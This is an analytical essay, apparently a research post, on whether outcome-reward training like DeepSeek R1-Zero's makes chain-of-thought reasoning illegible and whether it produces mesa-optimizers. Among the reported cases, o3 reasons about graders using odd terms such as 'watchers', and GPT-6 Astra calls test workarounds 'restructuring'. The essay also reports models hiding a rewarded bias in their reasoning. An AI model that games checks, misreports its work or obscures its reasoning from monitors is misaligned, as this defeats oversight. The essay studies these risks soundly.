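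A milder drift is still possible, especially on harder problems than those in MATH-500. DeepSeek could check for it by comparing the accuracy of the Chinese, English and mixed responses sampled for the same question during training. If mixed responses did better than Chinese ones but no better than English ones, the reward was favouring English. If they did better than both, switching between languages was probably useful in itself.

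## Does outcome reward pull reasoning away from text that people can read?

Outcome reward leaves a model free to change how it writes, and researchers found ordinary words taking on new uses during the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The evidence that R1-Zero's writing changed similarly is weak. The best-known measurement of its legibility comes from a study that also tested R1. The study's result for R1 did not hold up when another researcher ran R1 through a different hosting company, and that rerun didn't include R1-Zero. Researchers also disagree about whether this kind of training normally makes reasoning hard to read or whether o3 is an outlier.

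Developers care whether reasoning stays readable because they read chains of thought, usually with the help of another model, to catch a model that is planning to cheat or deceive. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, argue that such a reader needs both legibility, meaning that a human can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning that the text contains all the reasoning a human would need to produce the same output.

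### Why the wording might drift

A base model learned to predict human text, so its first chains of thought resemble human text. Outcome reward does little to keep them that way. Suppose a model can call whoever checks its work "the grader" or "the watcher", and is right equally often with either word. On average, GRPO makes neither word more likely. But in any one batch, one word will happen to appear in more of the correct responses, and training will make it slightly more likely. The next batch starts from the updated model, so these random changes can add up over thousands of steps, and the reward does nothing to restore the usual word.

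The penalty for moving away from a reference model discourages drift from readable text, but DeepSeek kept updating R1-Zero's reference, so the penalty could only slow that drift.

Drift would be faster if the new wording helped the model earn reward, for instance because a developer also rewarded short responses. But reward can also slow drift. A model can use its own text because it learned from human writing what usually follows from what. If it strays too far from that writing, its next steps will probably get worse, and it will earn less reward.

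Meta reported both effects from training Code World Model, an open model for programming. Gibberish usually received lower rewards and became rarer early in reinforcement learning. It could increase later, when training reinforced some successful gibberish responses, especially on long software engineering tasks. So reasoning can drift away from readable text under outcome reward, but we can't tell from the argument how far it will go.

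### Four kinds of hard-to-read text

People call a chain of thought illegible for at least four different reasons, and outcome reward may have little to do with some of them.

Language mixing is the mildest departure from readable text, since a bilingual reader or a translation program can usually recover the meaning. R1-Zero probably inherited the mixing from its base model.

A model can compress its reasoning by leaving words out. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn looked for this in DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model trained with a length penalty and a reward for staying in one language. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model dropped verbs and spaces as it went on, and shortened the animals' names. These changes often saved no tokens. "Dog" takes one token, for example, while "Dg" takes two, and one 92-token passage came to 89 tokens when 1a3orn wrote its words out in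 full. The model was therefore more likely imitating people's hurried notes than using a private code to save tokens. R1-Zero had no length penalty, and its responses grew longer, so there was little reason for it to compress its text.

In semantic drift, the model uses words in a different sense, which is harder to catch because the words still look normal. In one harmless example, OLMo-3 uses "wait" to introduce a correct restatement.

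The last kind is degenerate repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop. The finished o3 is known for strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". When nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer, asked it to think about a phrase made of such words, it wrote the same 14-word sequence 14 times before moving on. Loops like this are easy to spot, but it's hard to tell whether they serve any function for the model.

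A single legibility score can't separate these. It can also reflect problems unrelated to training, since a badly configured server can make a sound model write nonsense.

### Jose's study of 14 models

The main attempt to measure R1-Zero's legibility is Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), which covers 14 models. For R1, Jose used the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder, and sampled three responses to each. GPT-4o then gave every chain of thought an illegibility score, with higher scores for harder text to read. For example, it later gave a score of 5 to three chains of thought that it described as "moderately legible with some syntactical errors".

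R1-Zero averaged 4.59 and R1 4.30. Alibaba's QwQ scored 3.78, and smaller models trained on R1's outputs scored about 3.3. The worst chains of thought mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, but the final answers were coherent again. Claude models' reasoning was much easier to read. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions and, among models with the same type of training, in larger models.

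The two DeepSeek scores are oddly close. The gap of 0.29 is small compared with the standard deviation of R1's scores, which was 2.13. If the scores are right, DeepSeek's edited examples and language reward barely made R1 easier to read than R1-Zero.

Jose also tested whether the models needed the illegible text. He cut their reasoning off at a legibility threshold and had them answer from what came before, which reduced accuracy by 53%. He took this as a sign that the illegible parts contributed to performance. But cutting a chain of thought short also removes any readable reasoning that comes later and leaves the model with less text to work from. To isolate the effect of the illegible text, Jose would have needed to cut readable chains of thought at similar points and compare the drops in accuracy.

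In a later experiment, a researcher who posts as lbernick gave QwQ complete chains of thought, sampled several answers from each, and compared their accuracy with the model's usual accuracy on the same question. Chains that GPT-4o rated less legible led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length, apparently because longer chains were both more useful and less legible.

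*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (lbernick, 2026) describes the limits of using language models as judges and the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. In lbernick's tests, different judges gave inconsistent scores, and those scores may also have reflected Chinese words that made sense in context. This could matter a lot for R1-Zero, because a judge that penalises Chinese will count harmless language mixing as gibberish.

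Emmons and colleagues also scored chains of thought with a language model, and they checked their method on text they had deliberately degraded. Such a check can show that a judge model detects obvious damage, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can detect semantic drift, where every sentence may look fine.

### The same test with another host

In April 2026, nostalgebraist repeated Jose's R1 experiment with the same code but a different host, and published the results as *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Both researchers used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that run open models. Jose's requests had gone to Targon, and nostalgebraist's went to Novita.

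| R1 on 100 GPQA Diamond questions | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Responses scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No response in the rerun scored above 5. (Jose's paper gave 29.4% for the most illegible group. From the files Jose had shared, nostalgebraist calculated 20.3% and couldn't explain the difference, but either figure is far from zero.)

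Jose had noticed before that some hosts returned readable text, but he had set them aside because they seemed to run quantised copies of R1, which store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. That would make the readable copies the damaged ones. But as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita both used 8-bit precision.

Accuracy is better evidence of which copy was damaged, and Novita's was more accurate. Its error rate was 11.5 points lower, about three times the standard error for samples of this size. Of Targon's 60 least legible responses, 42 were wrong. On the questions where Targon's text had been worst, its answers were wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for Novita's. That gap is probably somewhat exaggerated because nostalgebraist picked those questions for Targon's bad results, but the overall error rates don't have that problem.

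Jose reported that final answers were perfectly coherent, which doesn't fit well with a faulty server. Such a fault should garble answers as well as reasoning, and nostalgebraist had seen that happen elsewhere. The rerun also doesn't show what was wrong at Targon, and there was no official copy to compare with because DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service. Still, I don't see how Targon's copy could be less readable and less accurate than another copy of the same model without some fault in how Targon ran it.

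Jose accepted the main point, calling the rerun "pretty convincing" and agreeing that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have tested the hosts' accuracy instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels, and that GPT-4o had sometimes given high scores to text that was readable but hard to follow. He thought his results for Alibaba's models were probably less sensitive to the choice of host, though he wasn't confident.

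He also defended part of the argument about usefulness, saying that illegible reasoning might help a model compared with no reasoning, even if readable reasoning would help it more. In another of his experiments, with 100 responses to each of 100 questions, legibility barely correlated with accuracy overall. The rerun shows that R1 didn't need gibberish to do well on these questions, but it doesn't test whether the gibberish was better than no reasoning.

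### What remains of the evidence on R1-Zero

The rerun covered only R1, so nobody has replaced R1-Zero's score of 4.59. I wouldn't put much weight on that score, because it comes from the same study and the same judge, and the hosting fault was large enough to account for nearly half of R1's score. R1-Zero's hosting could have had a similar fault, or R1-Zero could really be less legible than R1.

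Li and colleagues found no mixing of Chinese and English in R1-Zero's answers to 500 English mathematics problems, which points towards the first possibility. If R1-Zero habitually lapsed into random words, some of them should have been Chinese. But the problems were easier than GPQA's, and the researchers always took the model's most likely next token, which tends to suppress strange text.

DeepSeek itself, however, described R1-Zero as poorly readable. It gave no measurement, and that description could cover anything from untidy layout to nonsense. As I recall, nostalgebraist considers R1-Zero much easier to read than o3.

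A proper test would be inexpensive by the standards of this field. Researchers could run R1-Zero's released weights, confirm that they reach the published accuracy, and have bilingual readers explain what randomly chosen passages mean. They could do the same with DeepSeek-V3-Base to find out whether reinforcement learning made R1-Zero's text less readable.

### What happened to o3's vocabulary

The best evidence of semantic drift comes from OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. They studied part of o3's reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. As training continued, o3 reasoned more about how someone might grade or monitor it. Unexpected words for this, such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", became more common and increasingly referred to monitoring or scoring that wasn't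 part of the task's scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only after extensive manual review.

o3's use of "Redwood" is stranger. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but o3 seems to use its name for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five test environments studied, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

A change of topic could explain part of the trend. If o3 reasons more about oversight, words such as "scoreboard" will refer to oversight more often even if their meaning stays the same. The early figures are also less certain, because the model rarely used the terms then. But a change of topic doesn't explain why it wrote "watchers" or "Redwood" where most people would write "graders" or "evaluators". A reader who didn't know what o3 meant by these words could easily miss a passage about avoiding detection.

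The finished o3 also greatly overuses some words. Earlier work by Schoen and colleagues found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. At that rate, a word that normally appears once in ten million words would appear six times in every thousand. These words were more common on science questions than in tests for deception, so o3 didn't use them only for reasoning it might hide.

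Outcome reward does not seem to explain all of this. OpenAI later released a few transcripts from before o3's safety training, and they were much less repetitive, with far fewer loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". This surprised Schoen, who concluded that most of the looping came from safety training, in which OpenAI fine-tuned the model directly on chains of thought. The unusual uses of "watchers" and "Redwood" were already present before safety training.

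So the gibberish is poor evidence about outcome reward. The change in vocabulary is better evidence, but we can't isolate the reward's effect from it, because OpenAI hasn't published o3's full training recipe or trained the same model with a different reward for comparison.

### Useless or partly useful by-products

Strange text could also become more common without improving the model's reasoning. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins an important game in red socks and then keeps wearing them. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when it reinforces a successful response, it reinforces any useless text along with the reasoning that led to the answer.

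Suppose a model writes 500 long responses, of which 300 are correct, and 500 short ones, of which 100 are correct. One in ten long responses, right or wrong, contains a meaningless phrase that has no effect on the answer, and none of the short ones do. The phrase then appears in 30 of the 400 correct responses (7.5%) and 20 of the 600 wrong ones (3.3%). Training will make the phrase more common because it makes long responses more common, but this effect should stop at one response in ten, when every response is long.

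But long responses with the phrase do no better than long responses without it. On average, the phrase should therefore become more common as long responses do, while still appearing in about one in ten of them. That share would rise only by chance or if the phrase had some real benefit.

Filler text could help a model without meaning anything. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens give it more computation before it answers. Filler might also help a model move on from a failed approach by putting some distance between that approach and what it writes next, which 1a3orn calls a context refresh. Neither benefit is guaranteed, though. When Gandhi and colleagues trained a Llama model on placeholder text of the same length as real reasoning, it did no better than before.

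Jose leaned towards a version of this idea before he published his paper. He suspected that the odd tokens weren't part of the reasoning but had become slightly useful to it, and he expected performance to get a little worse without them. The 53% drop he found is hard to reconcile with that expectation, unless most of the drop came from losing everything after the cut.

The two sides of the wider dispute now largely agree about o3. Both think the long identical loops probably do nothing. Schoen insists that other uses of the same odd words carry meaning, and the evidence on "watchers" supports that. nostalgebraist grants that some uses are plausibly useful but doubts that they are a sign of better reasoning, partly because o3 seemed unable to make sense of its own phrases when asked to interpret them. Schoen replies that a model may be able to use words while it reasons even if it can't explain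 them when someone else quotes them. That's reasonable, since writing an explanation is a different task. A better test would replace the odd words with ordinary ones partway through a response and measure the effect on the answer.

Even fluent text may not show how a model reached its answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that written reasoning improves accuracy but "isn't necessarily faithful" to what goes on inside the model.

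### Is drift the default?

In 2026, Schoen argued online with nostalgebraist and 1a3orn about what happens if a developer rewards outcomes and does nothing to keep the reasoning readable.

Schoen expects significant semantic drift, without predicting a new language or endless loops, and thinks developers could probably prevent it with little effort if they tried. Schoen's evidence includes o3, Meta's report of gibberish, DeepSeek's decision to fix R1-Zero's readability, and GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. Schoen suspects that other companies whose models reason in clear English trained them to, either directly or by starting from an earlier model's readable reasoning.

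The Codex figure is a 34-fold increase over GPT-5, but only about one token in 180. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in their sentences and were more common when the model was stuck in a loop. The foreign words are mostly language mixing, so they add little to the case for semantic drift.

nostalgebraist and 1a3orn think o3's hard-to-read reasoning is an exception. They have read reasoning from many other companies' models, including some that are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning, and found nearly all of it much closer to ordinary English. They think the pressure to get answers right doesn't strongly favour either readable or unreadable text, so the result depends on the starting model and the details of training. nostalgebraist adds that if unreadable reasoning were the default, someone else should have produced it by following a simple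 recipe and ignoring legibility. R1-Zero was trained in roughly that way, and nostalgebraist says its reasoning was more readable than o3's.

1a3orn also thinks that style passes from one generation of models to the next, because developers often use one model's reasoning traces in the mid-training of its successor. If OpenAI trained its later models on o3's traces, those models' oddities aren't independent evidence of drift. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it did, so this is a guess. 1a3orn suspected that the published o3 examples were picked for their strangeness. After seeing figures on how common the odd words were, 1a3orn accepted that the strangeness was real but still thought the examples were cherry-picked.

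nostalgebraist eventually objected that Schoen's view didn't seem to rule anything out. An unreadable model would support it, and a readable one could be explained by training that nobody outside the company knows about. R1 had been used both ways. Schoen first cited Jose's result as evidence of drift in R1, and then, when nostalgebraist described R1 as readable, pointed out that DeepSeek had trained it to be. Schoen answered that R1-Zero was the relevant model all along, because DeepSeek added those measures to fix it, and that R1 could still have some of the problem left.

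The objection seems right about commercial models. If we don't know whether a company trained its model to write clearly, clear writing can't count against Schoen. But the objection also applies to the view that legibility depends on the starting model and the recipe, because that view fits both readable and unreadable models. o3 doesn't fit any simple explanation well, because the stage in which OpenAI trained directly on its reasoning seems to have made that reasoning more repetitive.

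Both views can be tested on runs with a known recipe. Researchers could take several base models, train each for a long time on outcomes alone, and have people explain passages from successive checkpoints. If Schoen is right, readers will do worse over time for most of the models. If the other view is right, the results will differ greatly between starting models, and a model that starts with clear reasoning will largely keep it.

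The replications described earlier weren't designed to test whether outcome reward makes reasoning less readable, and their results are mixed. Mistral-7B ended up writing incoherent text in several languages, while most of the models Kou and colleagues tested hardly changed their use of reflective words. Most of the replication runs were also far shorter than R1-Zero's, so slow drift would not have shown up in them.

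### Developers' reports from 2026

Anthropic's models no longer look like good evidence for the importance of the starting model. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic had said that it stopped directly rewarding the content of chains of thought with Claude 4.5, but still fine-tuned new models on earlier models' reasoning before reinforcement learning. Their reasoning stayed readable, as the starting-model view predicts. It then emerged that Anthropic had accidentally shown chains of thought to its reward graders in some training episodes for several recent models. The graders could have favoured readable text, so the models' readable reasoning is consistent with both views.

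Reasoning text may also be getting harder to read. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 describes its reasoning as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. This is a small change in the direction Schoen would expect, but denser text could just as well be compression. It could also have many causes besides outcome reward.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is more informative because OpenAI tried to find out why Astra's reasoning was harder for another model to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap came from shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also wrote little or nothing more often. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. In Emmons and colleagues' terms, this is mostly a loss of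 coverage.

Some loss of legibility remained. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described a workaround as normal restructuring of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about bypassing the rules. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible" and doesn't consider it clear evidence of deliberate concealment. Even when every word in such a passage is plain English, the reader gets the wrong idea of what the model is doing, so this kind of euphemism is closer to semantic drift than to gibberish.

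OpenAI is "fairly confident" that its grading put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chains of thought. If that is right, a very capable model can go through a great deal of reinforcement learning and still write mostly readable reasoning when it writes any. This is evidence against a strong version of the drift view, but only weak evidence against Schoen's narrower one. Astra may have inherited its style from earlier models, and the monitor in these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, is from the same model family and might understand shifted vocabulary that a person would misread.

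R1-Zero also did not show the shorter reasoning seen in Astra. Its responses grew longer as it improved, whereas OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

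## Do the behaviours show that the model learned to optimize?

R1-Zero's behaviours are fair evidence that rewarding correct answers can make a model search more for solutions, even when nobody specifies how it should search. They are very weak evidence that the model acquired a goal of its own, because DeepSeek's evidence about the model's reasoning comes mainly from problems with one accepted answer, and a model with a slightly different goal could have given the same answers.

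### What a mesa-optimizer is

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard version of the worry that a trained model might pursue an objective of its own. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer by this definition, because it searches through settings of a network's parameters for ones that earn more reward.

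If training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, that model is called a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective. Developers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to give good results in training.

The definition is about what happens inside a system, not how it behaves. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a model can be very good at solving problems without being an optimizer.

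R1-Zero can look like an optimizer because of how it solves problems. It proposes an approach, checks the result, and sometimes switches to another approach, much as a search tests candidates against an objective. But these steps are behaviour, observed in the text it writes, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer" that would settle whether a given model is one.

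### Conditions that favour one

Their main argument about when mesa-optimizers appear concerns varied tasks. Training can put its effort into habits that each suit one kind of problem, or into a general ability to search. In their toy model, training has P bits of effort to spend, where each bit halves the range of possible behaviours. Building a model that can do x bits of search on each problem costs f(x), and training divides the rest among N kinds of problem. Each kind then gets

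(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training has 100,000 bits to divide between habits and search. Bits put into habits are split evenly among the kinds of problem, while each bit of search takes 1,000 bits of training but helps with every kind. With 100 kinds of problem, habits alone provide 1,000 bits for each kind, while dividing training equally between habits and search provides only 500 + 50 = 550. With 10,000 kinds, habits alone provide 10 bits for each kind and the equal division provides 5 + 50 = 55, so search is worth including once the problems vary enough.

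The table sets this and their other main conditions beside R1-Zero's training.

| Condition that favours a mesa-optimizer | Reasoning behind it | R1-Zero's training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varied tasks | Search adapts to each new problem | Mathematics, code, science and logic |
| Pressure towards simple models | A search procedure can be simpler to encode than many separate habits | Some, as in neural networks generally |
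| People in the training data | Predicting people involves modelling how they pursue goals | The base model learned to predict human text |
| A gradual path | Training takes small steps, so a partly developed search must already help | The base model sometimes checked its work |
| Memory | The model can store intermediate results | It could reread its own text, up to the length limit |
| No penalty on computing time | Search takes longer than habit | No penalty on length, only a limit |

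R1-Zero fits these conditions well, but they are hypotheses. Hubinger and colleagues gave theoretical arguments rather than examples because they expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Several of the conditions also hold for ordinary text prediction, so they give little reason to single out R1-Zero.

R1-Zero's training stands out because it let the model write at length. A long search would hardly fit into the computation a network does for one token, but it can continue over thousands of tokens. If Hubinger and colleagues are right about memory and time, its training should have favoured search in the written reasoning more than search hidden in the network.

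### How commentators read the run

ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) ranked R1-Zero as more important than R1, the product DeepSeek built after it, because R1-Zero "removes the human bottleneck". People can supply only so many worked examples, and only in some subjects. Without them, R1-Zero scored 14% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to test how well a system adapts to new problems, compared with 15.8% for R1. ARC Prize concluded that models don't need human-labelled examples to reason accurately and legibly in domains where answers are easy to verify.

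The similar scores support that conclusion reasonably well. ARC Prize also called the run a prototype for scaling with "zero human bottlenecks", which goes too far. R1-Zero's base model had learned from human text, and people still have to supply problems with checkable answers.

None of this is a claim that R1-Zero learned to optimize. ARC Prize's own table lists the model's method as "no search" because ARC Prize uses "search" for systems that explore several chains of thought in parallel while answering a question, and R1-Zero writes only one. The label leaves open whether a single chain of thought can contain a search.

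Some alignment researchers took R1 as a sign that reasoning models may need no search method more elaborate than guessing and checking. They compared the field's direction with DeepMind's game-playing programs. AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, and its successor AlphaZero skipped the human games and became stronger. On this view, developers use imitation to get reinforcement learning started and can discard imitation later, and safety researchers have paid too little attention to what comes after that.

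Critics of the comparison replied that Go supplies a perfect score and endless new games, which most tasks don't. R1-Zero also resembles AlphaGo Zero less than its name suggests. Its base model had already learned to imitate human text before DeepSeek trained it without worked examples, so in this respect the run is closer to AlphaGo, which first learned from human games.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks reinforcement learning plays a much smaller role in today's models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that in practice an AI can achieve impressive things only by searching for actions that bring about the outcomes it aims for or by imitating people. He expects an AI that relies on search to pursue its aims by any available means unless developers find a way to prevent this. But he thinks language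 models get their abilities "almost entirely from imitative learning".

Byrnes is very pessimistic about AI systems that search for ways to reach their goals, but he doesn't treat current language models as good examples of them. He cites Yue and colleagues, Venhoff and colleagues, and Karan and Du as evidence that reinforcement learning plays a small role. That evidence is too weak to justify his phrase "almost entirely". In Zhang and colleagues' tests, for instance, Karan and Du's sampling method fell well short of reinforcement learning. A commenter on Byrnes's essay also objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so findings from 2025 may not apply for long.

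### From the behaviours to a mesa-optimizer

The argument that these readings suggest has five steps.

1. DeepSeek rewarded the final answer and left the model free to reach it in any way.
2. During training, the model did more that looks like search, such as checking results and abandoning approaches.
3. Outcome reward therefore selects for search.
4. A search needs a criterion of success, to decide which attempts to keep.
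5. The model's criterion may differ from the reward.

If every step holds, rewarding outcomes could produce a model that is good at pursuing something its developers never intended.

DeepSeek left the method of reasoning almost entirely open. The increase in search is less certain, because longer responses could explain much of the rise in R1-Zero's reflective words. The Mistral-Small-24B run is better evidence of that increase, since verification and backtracking went from almost absent to common.

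### Did the reward select for search?

In one sense, outcome reward can clearly produce search, since GRPO reinforces checking when attempts that include it are right more often. But this doesn't show that outcome reward has a special tendency to produce search. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, the number puzzle used in several replications, using demonstrations and a learned critic instead of a program that checks answers, and self-correcting search still emerged. The task may therefore matter more than the source of the reward, since doing well at Countdown is hard without trying combinations and rejecting the ones that fail. Some Qwen2.5 models also became much more accurate at mathematics without verifying or backtracking more.

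A model can also write out a search without searching internally. It may produce each new attempt in a list only by continuing the list in a familiar order. It could also compare several options internally before it writes anything. Kambhampati told Science News that researchers don't really understand how these models work internally. We can't tell from a transcript alone which of these is happening.

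*Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes how a model's written reasoning could diverge from its internal reasoning during training. Both can earn the reward, so whichever develops first for a part of the task may take over that part. If the network learns to produce an answer directly, the written steps may survive because the reward does nothing to remove them. A transcript full of search could therefore contain steps the model no longer needs. This seems more likely for easy questions than for the competition problems on which R1-Zero improved so much. The probe experiments on R1 are consistent with this, because its text contributed more on hard questions.

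One could treat the model and its text as a single system, since the network rereads everything it has written. A search in the text would then be internal to the system, and R1-Zero would be a mesa-optimizer in a weak sense. This is a reasonable way to apply the definition. Such a search is also somewhat less worrying, because people can at least read it.

### What the model checks against

The clearest look inside a model trained like R1-Zero comes from Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with R1-Zero's two rewards, and the resulting model lists attempts in a rigid format and marks each one as working or not.

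In one example, the model has to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40. It first tries 40 − 14 − 20, miscalculates the result as −10, and writes "(not 28)". The correct result is 6, so the model is still right to reject the attempt. After three more failures, it tries 40 × 14 / 20, gets 28 and writes "(this works)". The model labels each attempt by whether the number it has just written matches the target, so the label doesn't guarantee that the arithmetic was correct.

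The researchers then looked for this comparison in the network by training linear probes to predict whether the model was about to declare success or failure. The probes were usually more than 90% accurate after the first few layers. The direction a probe found also affects what the model does next, since adding it to the model's activations could make the model announce success after a failed attempt, or failure after a successful one.

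Lee and colleagues also examined the attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier text to the current position. Of 576 heads, 33 put at least a tenth of their attention on the target number when the model reached a correct solution. Switching off as few as three of these 33 heads was enough to disable the check. They describe the heads as a necessary part of a larger mechanism.

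This is good evidence that a search needs a criterion, at least in one small model on one game. The criterion is inside the network, and changing it changes the outcome. But the model reads it from the prompt. The target is 28 in one puzzle and 65 in the next, and the model has no lasting preference for either. Lee and colleagues also found similar components in the base model before reinforcement learning, so training may not have built the check from scratch.

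Most mathematics problems don't state the answer in the question, so R1-Zero must often have used other checks, such as substituting a root back into the equation. These checks could be separate rules of thumb. In an earlier example, a base model abandoned a calculation because it gave a negative number of residents. A model could learn hundreds of rules like that one and backtrack often without representing an objective that they all serve.

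### Why a fixed answer can't reveal a different goal

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a maze. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will take the same paths and earn the same rewards. Their behaviour will differ only when they encounter a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

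The problem arises because training scores what a model does, not what it aims for. In their notation, training chooses the parameters θ that maximise

O_base(π_θ)

where π_θ is the behaviour of the model with those parameters and O_base is the training objective. If the model is a mesa-optimizer, π_θ is the behaviour that scores best on its own objective, O_mesa. But O_mesa doesn't appear in the expression, so any O_mesa that leads to the same behaviour in training gets the same score.

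Mathematics with a reference answer makes it especially hard to tell which criterion a model is using. The model could be searching for the true answer, for the answer a marker would accept, or for an answer that survives two different checks. If the reference answer is 77 and the model is good at the problem, all three searches end at 77 and earn the same reward. Higher accuracy therefore shows that the model's criterion, if it has one, agrees better with the answer key, but not which criterion it is.

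Programming leaves more room for differences, because a program can pass the tests without solving the general problem. But if R1-Zero had learned to write programs that simply return the expected outputs, this would have shown that the reward differed from what DeepSeek intended. It wouldn't have shown that the model had a separate objective, because the model would still have been doing what the reward favoured.

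Researchers can't rely on a model's stated reasoning to identify the criterion it learned. *Do models say what they learn?* describes training a 7-billion-parameter chat model to decide on loan applications, with a reward for a simple bias such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide entirely by the rewarded attribute but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning. The learned criterion matched the reward, so the experiment isn't an example of a model learning a goal that differs from its reward.

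A student project provides some evidence that a nearly perfect criterion can still be unsafe to optimize. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown and found that a linear probe could identify its correct solutions almost perfectly. When they made the probe part of the reward, performance collapsed, plausibly because the model learned to satisfy the probe without solving the puzzle. Since Yeung and Ramaswamy chose to optimize that signal, their result doesn't show that a model adopts such a signal as its own objective. It shows only that a probe's accuracy on ordinary responses is little guarantee of its accuracy once a model is trained to satisfy it.

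So the model's criterion may well differ from the reward, but this is true of training in general, whether or not anyone sees an "aha moment".

### Strategies and goals

Proposing, checking and backtracking are strategies that can serve almost any goal. Gandhi and colleagues' Llama model learned them by imitation, which didn't require it to acquire a new goal.

The alignment worry is about a goal that stays the same across situations and that the model would pursue outside its training problems. When the model checks whether an attempt equals 28, the criterion lasts only as long as the puzzle. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have coherent objectives of the first kind, but they admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. R1-Zero's behaviours don't help answer that question, because they concern how the model worked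 on one problem at a time.

### Unspecified search or a borrowed procedure

The best argument for taking the behaviours seriously doesn't depend on the model having goals. Hubinger and colleagues listed unintended optimization as a danger in its own right, meaning that a system might come to run a powerful search that its programmers never asked for. Outcome reward can clearly push a model towards this. It can also improve a habit as well as reinforce it, since the timing of OLMo-3's "wait" improved during reinforcement learning. A model that gets better at checking where it has made mistakes is searching better, and no one specified when it should check.

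The best argument against the view that the model learned to optimize is that it borrowed a procedure from human writing, and the reward led it to use that procedure more often and at better times. This explanation accounts for what researchers have observed in R1-Zero without assuming that the model represents any objective beyond solving the problem it was given.

The second account needs fewer assumptions, so it is the better default for R1-Zero. It offers only limited reassurance, because a procedure that begins as imitation can still be an effective search, and a long enough training run could improve it beyond anything in the original text.

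### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could test the two accounts by extending Lee and colleagues' setup. They would train one copy of a base model on Countdown with an outcome reward, and another only to imitate search transcripts written by a simple program, until the second copy tried and rejected combinations as often as the first. The untrained base model would be a further comparison.

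Each training prompt would give the same number twice, once as the target and once as the number that a checker will accept. The reward would therefore be the same whichever one the model aimed for. After training, the researchers would change the situation in several ways.

| Change after training | If the model has a borrowed procedure | If it searches for an objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alter the target inside the network halfway through, from 28 to 30 | It judges attempts against 30 but tries them in the same order | Its later attempts move closer to 30 |
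| Define a new operation that makes the puzzle easy | It keeps listing the usual combinations | It uses the operation when this brings it closer to the target |
| Make the target and the checker's number differ | Its choice depends on wording and layout | It pursues the same one however the prompt presents them |
| Offer a choice between a program that meets the request and one that only passes the checker | Its choice is unrelated to its choice in Countdown | It favours the request or the checker, as it did in Countdown |

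The comparison models matter because a language model can often follow a new instruction without reinforcement learning. If the rewarded model behaved like the imitator on every test, a copied procedure would be enough to explain its behaviour. If only the rewarded model redirected its attempts or used the new operation, outcome reward would have taught it something closer to optimization.

A model that pursued the checker's number across wordings and tasks, even when the prompt asked for something else, would be the best evidence of a goal that nobody chose, though only for a small model trained on a number game. Researchers could run similar behavioural tests on R1-Zero itself, whose weights are public, but they would first need two criteria that always agreed in its training and that a new test could make disagree. Such a pair is hard to find because DeepSeek hasn't published the training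 questions.
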